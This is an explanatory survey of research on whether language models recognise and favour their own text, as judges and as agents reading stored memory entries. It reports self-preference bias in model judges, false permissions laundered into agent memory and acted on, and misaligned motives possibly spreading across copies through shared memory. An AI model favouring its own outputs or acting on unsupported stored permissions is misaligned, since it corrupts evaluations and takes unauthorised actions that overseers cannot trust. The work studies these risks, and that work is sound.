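# Self-recognition and self-preference in language models that read their own text

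## What it means for a language model to read its own text

Language models often read text written by language models, and sometimes that text is their own. A model may grade answers that include its own, review an action it has just proposed, or consult notes from an earlier session. Researchers study whether a model can tell its own text from text by other models or people (self-recognition), whether it rates its own text more favourably (self-preference), and whether recognition causes the preference. A newer question is whether agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling tools and acting on the results, give a stored note more weight because they wrote it.

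An agent that answers support requests for a software company might start a session with one line from an earlier session in its prompt, "customer is on the enterprise plan". The customer then asks for a credit that only enterprise accounts receive. The customer may have typed that line in an earlier chat, or the agent may have guessed it from the size of an invoice or copied it from a web page. The line looks the same in every case. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of interaction histories around this problem, each pair with the same claim from different sources. In their illustration, a user's own statement and a third party's unconfirmed report are both stored as "The user lives in Seattle", although only the user's statement could justify changing the user's profile.

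### Probabilities, turns and judges

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, the software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. Reading uses the same computation. Run over a finished text, the model yields a probability for each token that actually occurs, whoever wrote it, and the probability of the whole text *x* of *n* tokens is the product

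p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Because this product shrinks as texts get longer, researchers usually report perplexity, which averages over the tokens:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

A text's perplexity would be 2 if the model gave every token probability 1/2, and 50 if it gave every token probability 1/50. Low perplexity means that the text is familiar to the model. A model's own output tends to be familiar to it because it mostly emits tokens to which it assigns high probability. Proverbs, boilerplate and the output of a closely related model also tend to be familiar, so familiarity is evidence of authorship but doesn't prove it.

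In a chat, the application divides the prompt into turns, with special markers between them. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists the four usual types. System turns hold instructions, a persona and descriptions of the available tools. User turns hold input from outside. Assistant turns hold the model's earlier outputs, including its reasoning and the actions it chose. Tool turns hold the results of tool calls, though some applications put these in the user turn instead. The division also affects which instructions the model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction an authority level and tells the model to put higher levels first.

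OpenAI (2024), in the first version of the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, describes the assistant turn as text sampled from the language model, but also notes that the application always sets a message's role. An application can therefore put a sentence written by a human or another model into the assistant turn, and the model will read it where its own replies normally appear.

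A judge is a language model asked to rate a text or choose between texts. Developers use judges to score benchmarks and produce training signals because human graders are slow and expensive. The standard set-up for studying judges that read their own work comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then used separate prompts to ask the same models which of two summaries was better and which one they had written. When judging, a model sees two summaries with no authors named and has no access to the session in which it wrote its own.

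The judge must answer "1" or "2", and the score is the model's output probability for the answer that points to its own summary, divided by the combined probability of both answers. The researchers ask twice, with the order swapped, and average the two scores. If the score is 0.9 when the judge's own summary comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, a mild preference. Most of the apparent self-preference in the 0.9 score came from favoring whichever summary was first. Order affected the choices of all three models tested: GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. In a second format, the judge sees only one text, with no other to compare it to, and either rates it from 1 to 5 or answers yes or no to "did you write this?"

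### How memory entries come to be written and read

Models keep nothing between calls except what the application sends them again, and *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, gives this as a reason for memory modules. Each session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with a fresh context. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists the user's instruction files and Claude's own notes as the two things that carry over. Anthropic's *Memory tool* works similarly for other applications, giving the model a directory of files it can create, read, update and delete.

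The write step turns a history into short records. Zhan and colleagues describe the history as a list of text spans, each with its role (system, user, assistant or tool), and the writer as a function that maps this list to a set of plain-language memories. Whether the memories keep the roles depends on the writer. Zhan and colleagues tested seven sets of writing instructions, and one of them, modelled on the memory system Mem0, deliberately leaves out source information.

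Writing also goes on over time. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, distinguish a one-shot writer, which sees the whole history, from an incremental one, which sees only its previous memory and the newest block of events:

Mₜ = W(Mₜ₋₁, Bₜ).

An incremental writer that makes an error passes it on to every later version. In one test case, which involves no attacker, a buyer starts with permission to spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer. A later amendment narrows this to lunches. Then a purchasing record, which cannot grant permission, lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the writer adds that category to the stored permission. A second model, the executor, receives the memory without the history, so a $6,000 order for refreshments appears to be permitted.

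When a later task begins, the system retrieves entries that look relevant and places them in the prompt. How much the agent can learn about their origin depends on what was stored with the text. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory shared by several agents, gives each entry an identifier, content, an owner, a visibility setting, references to its sources and an optional trust label, on the grounds that content alone cannot show where a record came from. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose also recording the authoring agent, a timestamp, the supporting evidence and a history of changes, and keeping raw observations separate from the agent's inferences. With such a record, the support agent could see that the enterprise plan was its own guess from an invoice.

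Safety researchers care about this cycle because a goal or permission stored in one session could steer later ones. In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that a misaligned motive too rare to show up in pre-release tests could still spread to other copies of a model through shared context and memory files. In the experiments of *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user dismissed an agent's request for confirmation on a trivial coding job, and the note the agent then wrote changed its actions in later high-stakes tasks.

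### Three cues that a text is the model's own

A model that reads a text can go by its style, by the turn in which it sits, or by an authorship label.

Style covers everything in the wording itself, including vocabulary, rhythm, punctuation and the way a summary is organized. A long answer has plenty of it, but "Customer is on the enterprise plan" has almost none, since any model or person might have written it. The write step of a memory system also rewords what it stores. A claim that came from the user may return in the model's phrasing, so even when a model can recognize the style, it indicates who wrote the sentence but not where the claim came from.

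A text's turn gives its position in the conversation but doesn't establish who wrote it. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates position by placing the same text in an assistant, user or system message, so that only the role marked by the template differs. The text in the assistant turn need not be the model's own. Conversely, notes that a model wrote and stored usually come back in the positions used for outside material. A file that an agent reads back through a memory tool arrives as a tool result, and an application that loads memory at the start of a session may paste it into the system or user turn.

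An authorship label is text in the prompt that names the writer, such as "notes you saved last week" or a heading over a block of entries. It is the easiest of these cues to store with an entry and to falsify. In one experiment, Panickssery and colleagues labeled pairs of summaries, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the labels swapped, to see whether the judge's choice would follow the label or the text.

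The cues can conflict within a single entry. Zhan and colleagues test, among other patterns, an assistant's suggestion that the user never accepted but the store records as the user's decision. A label on that entry would name the user, although the idea and probably the wording came from the model. An experiment on one cue therefore cannot show how a model treats the others, and much of the apparent disagreement between studies of "own text" arises because they vary different cues.

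### Which self

Even with perfect records, "its own" would be ambiguous. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists what a language model's "I" might refer to: the architecture and its trained weights, the computational process that produced the words, all the copies running at once, or a single conversation together with its suspended state. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) turns several such readings into explicit criteria. If the self is the running instance, only this process with this live context counts, and a replay of the same context is a different self. If the self is the weights, the same parameters count wherever they run, and any change to them makes a different individual. If the self is the family, every checkpoint, fine-tuned version and successor belongs to it. The paper also considers a self that consists of a goal and one that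 consists of preferences. The instance, weights and family criteria give different answers about whether stored notes are the model's own.

| Sense of "self" | Note from yesterday's session, same model | Note from a copy running in parallel | Note from the version before an upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | not its own | not its own | not its own |
| Same model (weights) | its own | its own | not its own |
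| Same family | its own | its own | its own |

Memory entries by definition outlast the session that produced them, so under the strictest interpretation an agent never reads its own memories. The situation in the last column is also ordinary, because a store of notes can remain when the developer replaces the model that uses it.

Asking the model which reading is right does not help much. In Hao and Ho's experiments, five open-weight models accepted an identical deployment as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. The figure was 70% after fine-tuning on short dialogues that described the model as its weight file, and 0% after fine-tuning on dialogues that described it as a running process. A model's account of its own boundaries seems to follow its training, so a definition based on that account would change with every new release.

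Panickssery and colleagues avoid the difficulty with what they call the prosaic interpretation. "Self" means only that the same underlying model produced the text, and "recognition" means only that the model's answers distinguish this text from text by others. The model need not have any notion of self. Recognition and preference can therefore occur separately. A model may favour its own texts without being able to identify them, for instance because it rates familiar text highly. With or without recognition, the preference counts as a bias only if it exceeds what the quality of the texts justifies.

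Li and colleagues also define their "functional self" by behaviour and leave experience aside, but they measure whether a model separates material in its own conversational role from material in other roles. A model could do that perfectly and still fail to identify which of two summaries it wrote. Unless stated otherwise, "own text" below means text that the same model generated. Text that merely appears in the assistant turn or carries the model's name is called text *presented* as its own.

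### From recognition to authority

The worry about memory is often that models recognise their own text and favour it, so an agent will trust its own notes too much. For the support agent, this inference requires four premises.

1. The agent takes the line about the enterprise plan to be its own.
2. Taking the line to be its own raises the agent's opinion of it, in the sense that the agent would rate it as more credible or better than the same line from another writer.
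3. The better opinion becomes reliance, so that the agent is more likely to grant the credit.
4. The added reliance is more than the line supports, given its content and how reliable its source is known to be.

The attribution in premise 1 has to rest on one of the three cues, and a six-word line read back through a tool offers little except a label. Premise 2 does not follow from self-preference in judges, because a judge may choose its own answer for being better or more familiar, regardless of who wrote it. The effect could also be the opposite if training has made a model wary of claims with no outside source.

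Premise 3 links two different measurements. A rating is an answer to a question about a text. Reliance is a change in what the agent does, and it can be written as the difference between the probability of an action *a* with the entry *m* in the prompt and without it, for the same request *q*:

R(m) = P(a | q, m) − P(a | q).

If the agent would grant the credit in 20% of runs without the line and in 70% with it, its reliance on the line is 50 percentage points. To measure how much ownership contributes, a researcher has to keep the words the same, change only whether the entry counts as the agent's own, and compare reliance in the two cases. High reliance alone would not show that ownership matters. The executors that Cerruti and colleagues tested acted on false permissions that other models had written, and the memory was their only evidence about the case.

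Premise 4 uses a standard from outside the model. Wang and colleagues separate what influences a decision from what supports it, and point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. But an agent's own note can deserve more weight than a stranger's remark in a chat, for example if the agent wrote it after looking the account up in the billing system. Only reliance beyond the weight the note deserves is extra authority.

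## Recognising one's own text from the text alone

A model cannot remember writing a text, so without an authorship label it can only judge whether the wording has the regularities that its own writing tends to have. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' cognitive abilities, calls this task "amnesic authorship attribution". Scores reported since 2024 range from well below chance to above 90%, largely because studies pose the question in different ways.

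### Two tests and what can distort them

Researchers test recognition in the same two formats as preference. In the pairwise test, a model sees two texts and picks the one it wrote, so guessing scores 50%. In the single-text test, it sees one text and answers whether it is the author, which is closer to the situation of an agent reading a stored note.

A model can score high or low because of answering habits that have nothing to do with authorship. When a model chooses between two texts, the main habit is favouring one position. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found that Claude 3 Opus favoured the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first, and that longer answers strengthened whichever preference a model had. If scores are averaged over both orders, a model that always picks the first answer gets 50%, which is chance level.

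Other details of a prompt can also reveal the answer. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, asked models which of two programs a named model had written. An early version of their prompt listed the two authors in the same order as the programs, and most models scored 86–99% from the order of the names alone.

With a single text, the habit is to say "mine" or "not mine" to almost everything. Barkhordar and Thapa put the yes-or-no question to GPT-5 about 1,668 programs, roughly a third of them its own, and it never said yes. Always answering no is right for two thirds of such a set, so raw accuracy makes a model that never recognises itself look fairly competent. The remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on the model's own texts with the success rate on everyone else's:

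BA = ½ · [ P(yes | own) + P(no | other) ].

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on its own programs and its accuracy on other models' programs, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On one benchmark, Grok 4 Fast claimed to have written 89% of its own programs and 72% of other models' programs, so its balanced accuracy was about ½ · (0.89 + 0.28), or 58%. This was the highest of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark that Barkhordar and Thapa tried, and the lowest was 49%. Raw accuracy over the same combinations ranged from 38% to 67%, and varied mostly with how readily each model claimed a program.

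### Three studies that disagree

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise their own news summaries. With no training for the task, GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and human writers with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to 50%. All three models did best against the human summaries, which were the only ones Llama 2 could tell from its own. GPT-4 did no better against Llama 2 than against GPT-3.5, although the researchers had expected Llama 2's summaries to be easier to distinguish because the model is less similar to GPT-4.

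GPT-4 saw each pair of summaries, written as three or four short highlights, in both orders. It chose its own text both times for 59.5% of pairs and the other text both times for 2.2%. For the remaining 38.3%, its choice changed with the order. Llama 2 chose the same position in both orders on practically every pair in that set, so its score averaged out to near 50%.

Most of the ability disappeared when the models saw one summary at a time. GPT-4 gave almost no probability to "yes" for any text, including its own, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 leaned towards claiming everything. GPT-4's probabilities still held some information about authorship that its answers did not show. The researchers divided its probability of "yes" for its own summary by the sum of that probability and the one for a rival summary of the same article. If GPT-4 gave 4% to its own text and 2% to the rival, for example,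 the score would be 0.67, even though it would deny writing either. On one-sentence summaries, the scores were 0.71 against humans, 0.64 against Llama 2 and 0.53 against GPT-3.5.

Davidson and colleagues adapted the security questions that banks use to check a customer's identity. They had ten models write questions whose answers should let a model recognise itself. All ten models then answered these questions without knowing their purpose, and the researchers discarded answers that named a model or its developer. Finally, each model had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

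To put these versions on one scale, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model gives each answer a score drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and picks the answer with the highest score. Scores for other models' answers have mean 0, and the score for its own answer has an unknown mean *X*, which measures recognition. With two answers, the chance of picking the right one is Φ(X/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. If *X* is 0, the model guesses. If *X* is 1, it should be right about 76% of the time with two answers and about 63% with three. For many of the models, the estimates of *X* from two, three and five answers agreed closely.

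On average, about half of the models appeared to recognise their own answers, but in individual pairings, models across the panel tended to claim the stronger model's answer, whether or not they had written it. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which one they had written. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were picking whichever answer they took to be the best. They had no direct measure of quality, however, and relied on the resemblance between the ranking implied by the models' choices and public benchmark rankings, to which GPT-4 was a clear exception.

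Some questions let particular models recognise their own answers with accuracy above 90%, often because of habits that are easy to spot. Llama 3 70B tended to open by complimenting the user, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a mild refusal before answering anyway. With answers limited to 100 words, Opus identified its own 82% of the time when they had such an opening and 62% of the time when they contained neither habit. No question gave more than five of the ten models an accuracy above 70%, and the models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

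Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) reported the most negative result in *Know Thyself?*. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. When the researchers asked each model whether it had written a given text, mean accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. A model that always answered no would have scored 90%.

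That comparison is weaker evidence against self-recognition than it seems, because only a tenth of the texts were the model's own. Suppose a model says yes to 60% of its own texts and 30% of the others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, would be 65%, so it can tell them apart to some extent, but its raw accuracy would be only 69%. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its own texts it finds with how often its claims are right, would be about 28%. Bai and colleagues report F1 scores below 30% for every model, but a model with a weak ability to recognise its own text could also score that low.

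In their harder test, each model had to name the author of a text from a list of all ten. Overall, the models were right 10–11% of the time, which is about chance. They named GPT or Claude models in 94–98% of their answers, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves. In their written reasoning, the models often linked good prose to a few "top-tier" families, so they were likely to credit a well-written text from another family to GPT or Claude.

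The test also requires a model to give its own name correctly. When the researchers simply asked GLM-4.5 who it was, it called itself Claude in half of the trials, and GPT-5 once dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that did not exist yet. A model could therefore recognise its own style and still fail. Telling the models in advance that the author was one of the ten barely helped.

### Why the results differ

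St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that these studies measured different things. Panickssery and colleagues used summaries, Davidson and colleagues used answers to open questions, and Bai and colleagues used single texts on mixed subjects. St. Amand and colleagues compared such choices directly in one experiment, using 250 requests from four sources: 50 how-to articles to summarise, 100 ordinary chatbot requests, 50 safety-sensitive questions and 50 programming problems. Every model answered every request and then tried to recognise its own answers.

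The researchers showed the answers in pairs or one at a time. In the user-turn version, they put the request, the answers and the question about authorship in a single user message. In the assistant-turn version, they put each answer in an assistant turn, as though the model had just given it, and explained in a later user message that another model's text might have replaced the original. When showing one text at a time, they told the model that half of the texts were its own. They showed each pair in both orders, swapped the digits that stood for yes and no, and weighted the model's own texts and other texts equally in the single-text scores.

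The user-turn tests covered 21 models from seven developers. Three of these ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 24 evaluators. The assistant-turn tests covered the 13 models that had results in every condition.

Models were typically more accurate with pairs of texts than with single texts, and with user turns than with assistant turns. Accuracy also varied more between models when they saw pairs. With pairs in a user turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 80% or more on all four kinds of task, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite fell significantly below chance on several kinds of task. With single texts, most models moved towards 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to eighth overall, and Qwen 3.0 80B from third to twelfth. Claude Opus 4.1 still did well on everything except code, and GPT-4.1 did well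 on all four kinds of task.

Testing a strong model on pairs of summaries would therefore show recognition, while testing a mixed group of models on single texts would show almost none, and both results would be correct for their own test. This account is incomplete, though, because St. Amand and colleagues compared models only with other models, even though they note that the choice of rival writers could matter. In the earlier work, GPT-4 found human summaries the easiest to tell from its own, so part of its 73.5% accuracy may have come from telling machine text from human text.

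### The quality heuristic

Davidson and colleagues noticed that models tend to claim authorship of whichever text seems better, which is now called the quality heuristic. A strong model that does this will appear to recognise its own text, because that text usually is better than its rivals', whereas a weak model will score below chance.

To measure the effect, St. Amand and colleagues needed an outside measure of how good each model is. They used Arena ratings, which come from a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for one. The ratings work as in chess, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. For each evaluator *j* and task *t*, they fitted a line

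accuracy = β · (evaluator's rating − writer's rating) + α,

with one slope β for all evaluators and a separate α for each combination of *j* and *t*. The slope shows how much recognition depends on the gap in quality. The value of α is the accuracy that the line predicts against an equally rated writer, where general quality should give no help.

The rating gap explained 23–34% of the variation in accuracy within an evaluator and task, depending on how the researchers presented the text. For GPT-4o in user-turn pairs, the fitted line predicts 56% accuracy against a writer of equal rating, 71% against one rated 100 points lower, and 41% against one rated 100 points higher. The same model may therefore seem to recognise its own text or to fail badly, depending on the other writer.

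| Presentation | Evaluators fitted above chance at equal rating | Mean fitted accuracy at equal rating | Change per 100 rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two texts, user turn | 21 of 23 | 59.9% | 15 points |
| One text, user turn | 19 of 23 | 54.0% | 6 points |
| Two texts, assistant turns | 12 of 12 | 59.8% | 9 points |
| One text, assistant turn | 8 of 12 | 51.6% | 5 points |

The table has 23 and 12 evaluators instead of 24 and 13 because one model had no Arena rating. The slopes for single texts look smaller partly because half of each single-text score comes from the evaluator's answers about its own texts, which don't depend on how good the rival writer is.

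When St. Amand and colleagues asked models which response was higher quality instead of which was their own original output, models that scored high on one question also scored high on the other. Differences in preference accounted for 61–89% of the variation in pairwise recognition, depending on the kind of task. For single texts the figure ranged from 4% to 75%, in part because all the scores were close to chance.

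Quality alone does not explain self-recognition. In user-turn pairs, 21 of 23 evaluators were above chance at equal rating, and for 17 of them the whole 95% interval lay above 50%. Qwen 3.0 80B had the highest fitted value, 78%, and Claude Opus 4.1 had 72%. St. Amand and colleagues take this as a sign that some models have a practical ability to recognise their own text.

An equal Arena rating doesn't rule out the quality heuristic, however. The ratings average the preferences of many voters over many subjects, and a model's preferences may differ from that average. If the same training shaped how a model writes and how it judges writing, it could prefer its own answer to an equally rated model's and claim it for that reason. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for length or correctness, so a model whose answers tend to be long could beat chance by claiming the longer one.

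A stricter check kept only pairs of models within 20 rating points of each other. In the full data, stronger models were much better at recognising themselves, and the correlation between rating and pairwise accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.80 across the four kinds of task. Among closely matched models, it fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. Some models still beat chance, but few comparisons remained, and a larger share of them were between models from the same developer, which may write alike. The check supports the idea that quality drives much of the apparent link between capability and recognition, but it leaves open how much recognition remains when quality is similar.

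Recognition was weakest when a model judged a single text placed in an assistant turn, as if it were the model's own last reply. Eight of the 12 evaluators were above chance at equal rating, but all 12 were within 5 percentage points of chance. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 54.4%.

### Length and documentation in code

Researchers can study the cues more closely in programs, because they can change a program's style without changing what it does. Barkhordar and Thapa had five models solve short Python problems, then tested pairwise recognition in 14 combinations of evaluator and opponent. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified its own code 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 but only 31.5% of the time against GPT-5. Length accounted for most of the difference. Across the 14 combinations, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the evaluator's solution was the longer one. Of the models they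 could test against every opponent, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the shortest code, and it scored about 30% against each opponent.

GPT-5 scored 81.9% at telling its own programs from Grok 4 Fast's, but it may have relied on superficial differences. All of its solutions contained a docstring, a short description at the start of a function, while only 17% of Grok's did. A rule that always picked the longer program would have scored 97.5%.

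Barkhordar and Thapa then removed the docstrings, comments and type annotations from the programs and gave the variables neutral names. The programs still passed and failed the same tests, but GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell to 45.2%. A simple classifier trained on examples of each model's code still identified GPT-5's programs 93.9% of the time, so the stripped programs contained plenty of evidence of who wrote them, which GPT-5 did not use in its answers. Something similar may hold for prose. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a model's predictions are less spread out after text it wrote itself than after text by other models, and this internal difference need not show up in its answers.

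Accuracy far below the 50% expected from guessing shows that a model can tell two styles apart but assigns them to the wrong authors. Barkhordar and Thapa asked GPT-5.3-Codex which of two programs Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the other author, and it was right 7.8% of the time. Opus had left out docstrings in almost all of its solutions, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 had included them in 98% of its own, so GPT-5.3-Codex may have relied on a belief about how Claude models write that was wrong for Opus. Alternatively, it may have credited the more polished program to the model it took to be stronger. DeepSeek-V3's results fit a similar mistake about its own style, since it kept claiming authorship of programs longer than the ones it writes.

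These results are limited because GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the five main evaluators, and the programs averaged 7 to 20 lines, much shorter than the code that models usually review. Models with stronger general abilities may do better, as they did in the prose tests. The experiments also used models as released, and researchers can improve self-recognition considerably by fine-tuning for it.

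### What this predicts for a short memory entry

None of these experiments used memory entries, so any prediction about memory entries is an inference. Models in these studies were helped by opening compliments, mild refusals, docstrings and differences in length. The support agent's line about the enterprise plan has none of these cues, and the agent has no second version to compare it with, so it probably could not tell from the wording whether it had written the line.

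The conditions in St. Amand and colleagues' work closest to reading a memory entry are those with a single text, where mean fitted accuracy at equal rating was 54.0% in a user turn and 51.6% in an assistant turn. Even these were probably easier, because the model saw a complete answer and the request that prompted it, and the prompt stated that half of the texts were the model's own. If a model is right 51.6% of the time and errs equally in both directions, its answer "mine" should raise the probability that the text is its own from 50% to about 52%.

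Brevity alone may not prevent recognition. When Panickssery and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of one-sentence news summaries, limited to 30 words each, it scored 0.67 at identifying its own. But it could see the article and the other summary, and when it saw one summary at a time, its score against GPT-3.5 was 0.53. Stating a bare fact also leaves a writer fewer choices than summarising an article, which requires selecting and ordering its main points.

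If someone asked an agent whether it had written such an entry, its answer would probably depend more on its tendency to say yes or no than on the entry. GPT-5 would be likely to say no and Grok 4 Fast to say yes, judging by their answers about code. The quality heuristic could also lead an agent to claim a note that a user had worded carefully, or to disown a clumsy abbreviation that it had written itself.

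Recognition is harder to predict for longer notes. Several pages of an agent's own planning notes give it much more evidence of style, and Claude Opus 4.1 had a fitted accuracy of 61.5% on full-length single answers in a user turn. But the models that Bai and colleagues tested were no better at naming authors from 500 words than from 100. Neither experiment put the text in a tool turn, where saved notes usually appear.

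## Signals of authorship inside the model

A simple classifier found evidence of authorship in GPT-5's stripped-down programs that GPT-5's own answers did not reflect. Researchers have examined the numbers a model computes while reading to find out which evidence it picks up.

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called its activations, using information from earlier tokens. The software saves part of the result in a key-value cache so that later tokens can use it without repeating the work. The activations and the cache depend only on the tokens and their order, and nothing in the computation marks a token as generated. If an application inserts exactly the sentence that the model would have written at that point, the activations are the same, apart from rounding, as if the model had written it.

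A model therefore has to infer authorship. It can use the text's style and, when the original conversation is in the prompt, it can also compare the text with what it was about to write or check where in the conversation the text first appeared.

### A direction for claiming authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked for a signal of authorship in a small open model whose activations they could read and edit. Their texts were summaries, answers about Wikipedia articles and continuations of existing documents. In pairwise tests, the model could distinguish its own text from human text in all four datasets and from other models' text in three.

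The model's own texts were often longer than the others, and it was using length to recognize them. After the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own text from human text, though usually less well. It mostly lost the ability to tell its text from that of other chat models.

Length may still be a legitimate cue. The judgments of the base model, which had no chat training, also varied with length, but it attributed the longer texts to someone else, although its own were longer. The chat model used length in the right direction, which suggests that it learned something about its own writing habits during chat training. When shown one text at a time, the chat model gave a higher probability of "yes" to its own text than to a human's in 52–66% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, versus 49–50% for the base model.

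The model didn't seem to use familiarity as a cue, though it would have been a better one. In the continuation task, the model's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs. Yet across all the comparisons, the correlation between relative perplexity and the model's claims of authorship never exceeded 0.16 and usually had the wrong sign.

To find what did drive the answers, Ackerman and Panickssery collected 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, where the model had attributed both correctly. They recorded its activations *h* just before it answered, averaged them over each group and subtracted:

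v = mean(h | own text) − mean(h | human text).

The result is a direction, *v*, in the space of activations. The researchers then removed any part of *v* that reflected only the form of the answer, such as "A" versus "B" or "I" versus "he".

Adding a moderate multiple of *v* at layers 14 to 16 of the model's 32 while it was answering made it claim to have written every text, whoever the real author was. Subtracting a moderate multiple made it deny having written any of them. For example, the unmodified model guessed that a journalist had written a news report about election lawsuits, but with *v* added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

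Forcing an answer in this way doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, so the researchers removed *v* from the activations at layer 16. The share of texts the model claimed fell from about 50% to under 30%, and its answers to unrelated questions did not change. Because the model claimed fewer texts regardless of who wrote them, the direction seems to control how willing it is to claim a text more than how accurately it does so.

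In a last experiment, the researchers added *v* only to the tokens of the text under review, not to the answer. This "colouring" made the model more likely to claim it had written the text, even when it had to choose between two texts by answering just "1" or "2".

The direction's meaning is less certain. Ackerman and Panickssery connect it to a concept of "self" in the model. Cheerful, conversational texts activated it most, and unpleasant or technical texts were at the other extreme. Since the researchers built it by contrasting the model's text with human text, it may instead represent something closer to "a chat assistant wrote this". That would also explain why the model struggled to tell its text from other assistants' once lengths were equal. A model relying on such a signal would be as likely to claim authorship of another assistant's note as of its own.

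### How surprised the model is by its own text

Authorship can also affect a model's processing when nobody asks about it. *From Simulation to Enaction* measures how widely a model spreads its predictions for the next token. The measure is entropy,

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ,

where *pᵥ* is the probability of token *v* and the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when it considers two tokens equally likely. Perplexity, by contrast, depends on which tokens actually occur in the text.

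The researchers took answers to 20 general questions, such as how vaccines work, from Llama 3.1 70B and four other chat models. Llama then read every answer in an assistant turn, in a user turn and with no chat formatting. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, with the largest gap in the assistant turn. To check that Llama's answers weren't simply easier to continue, the researchers repeated the test with each of the five models as reader, and every model had its lowest entropy on its own text.

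The gap depends on a model's size and training. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama showed no gap. OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, has public checkpoints from each stage of training, which let the researchers see when the gap appeared. After fine-tuning on example answers, OLMo had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text only in the assistant turn, and higher entropy on its own text elsewhere. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it had lower entropy on its own text in all three formats, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened the gap.

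To explain the gap, the researchers looked at surprise, S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that occurs. When a model samples its own tokens, its average surprise equals its entropy. For example, if it gives one token a 90% probability and another 10%, their surprises are 0.11 and 2.30 nats, and the average weighted by probability is an entropy of 0.33 nats. Text from another source will often contain more of the unlikely tokens.

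The researchers then held a context fixed, appended one token chosen from a range of likely and unlikely candidates, and measured the entropy H′ of the next prediction. The relative change roughly followed a line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β.

Tokens that were more surprising than expected raised entropy, and those that were less surprising than expected lowered it. The slope *a* was similar in chat and ordinary web text, and in the base model. The constant β was strongly negative only in the chat format, so entropy fell there even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

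To test causation, the researchers had to change the model's internal record of surprise without changing the text. They grouped Llama's activations by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged each group. Pushing the activations towards the high-surprise average raised entropy, and pushing them towards the low-surprise average reduced it. A similar push along the model's internal representation of its own entropy had almost no effect. Surprise therefore affects how confidently the model continues, which could produce a gap between its own text and other text. The researchers claim that surprise explains only part of this gap, and they have no complete account of how it arises.

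### Checking a text against a plan

*From Simulation to Enaction* also tested whether a model can report that someone else wrote the start of its answer. Such text is called a prefill. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, Llama 3.1 70B tends to settle on a particular food before writing its first word. When the researchers started its reply with "Haggis is", the rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the user had asked about haggis.

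The researchers told the model that there was a 50% chance of a prefill and asked it to say at the end of its answer whether there had been one. In the five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. To find out what the verdict was based on, they let the model choose its own topic, then replaced the cached keys and values of the user's question with those of a question about a different topic. The model then wrongly reported a prefill in all eight subject areas. It did so even when they made the replacement after the answer was complete, so it seems to compare its answer with the plan stored at the question only when it has to give a verdict.

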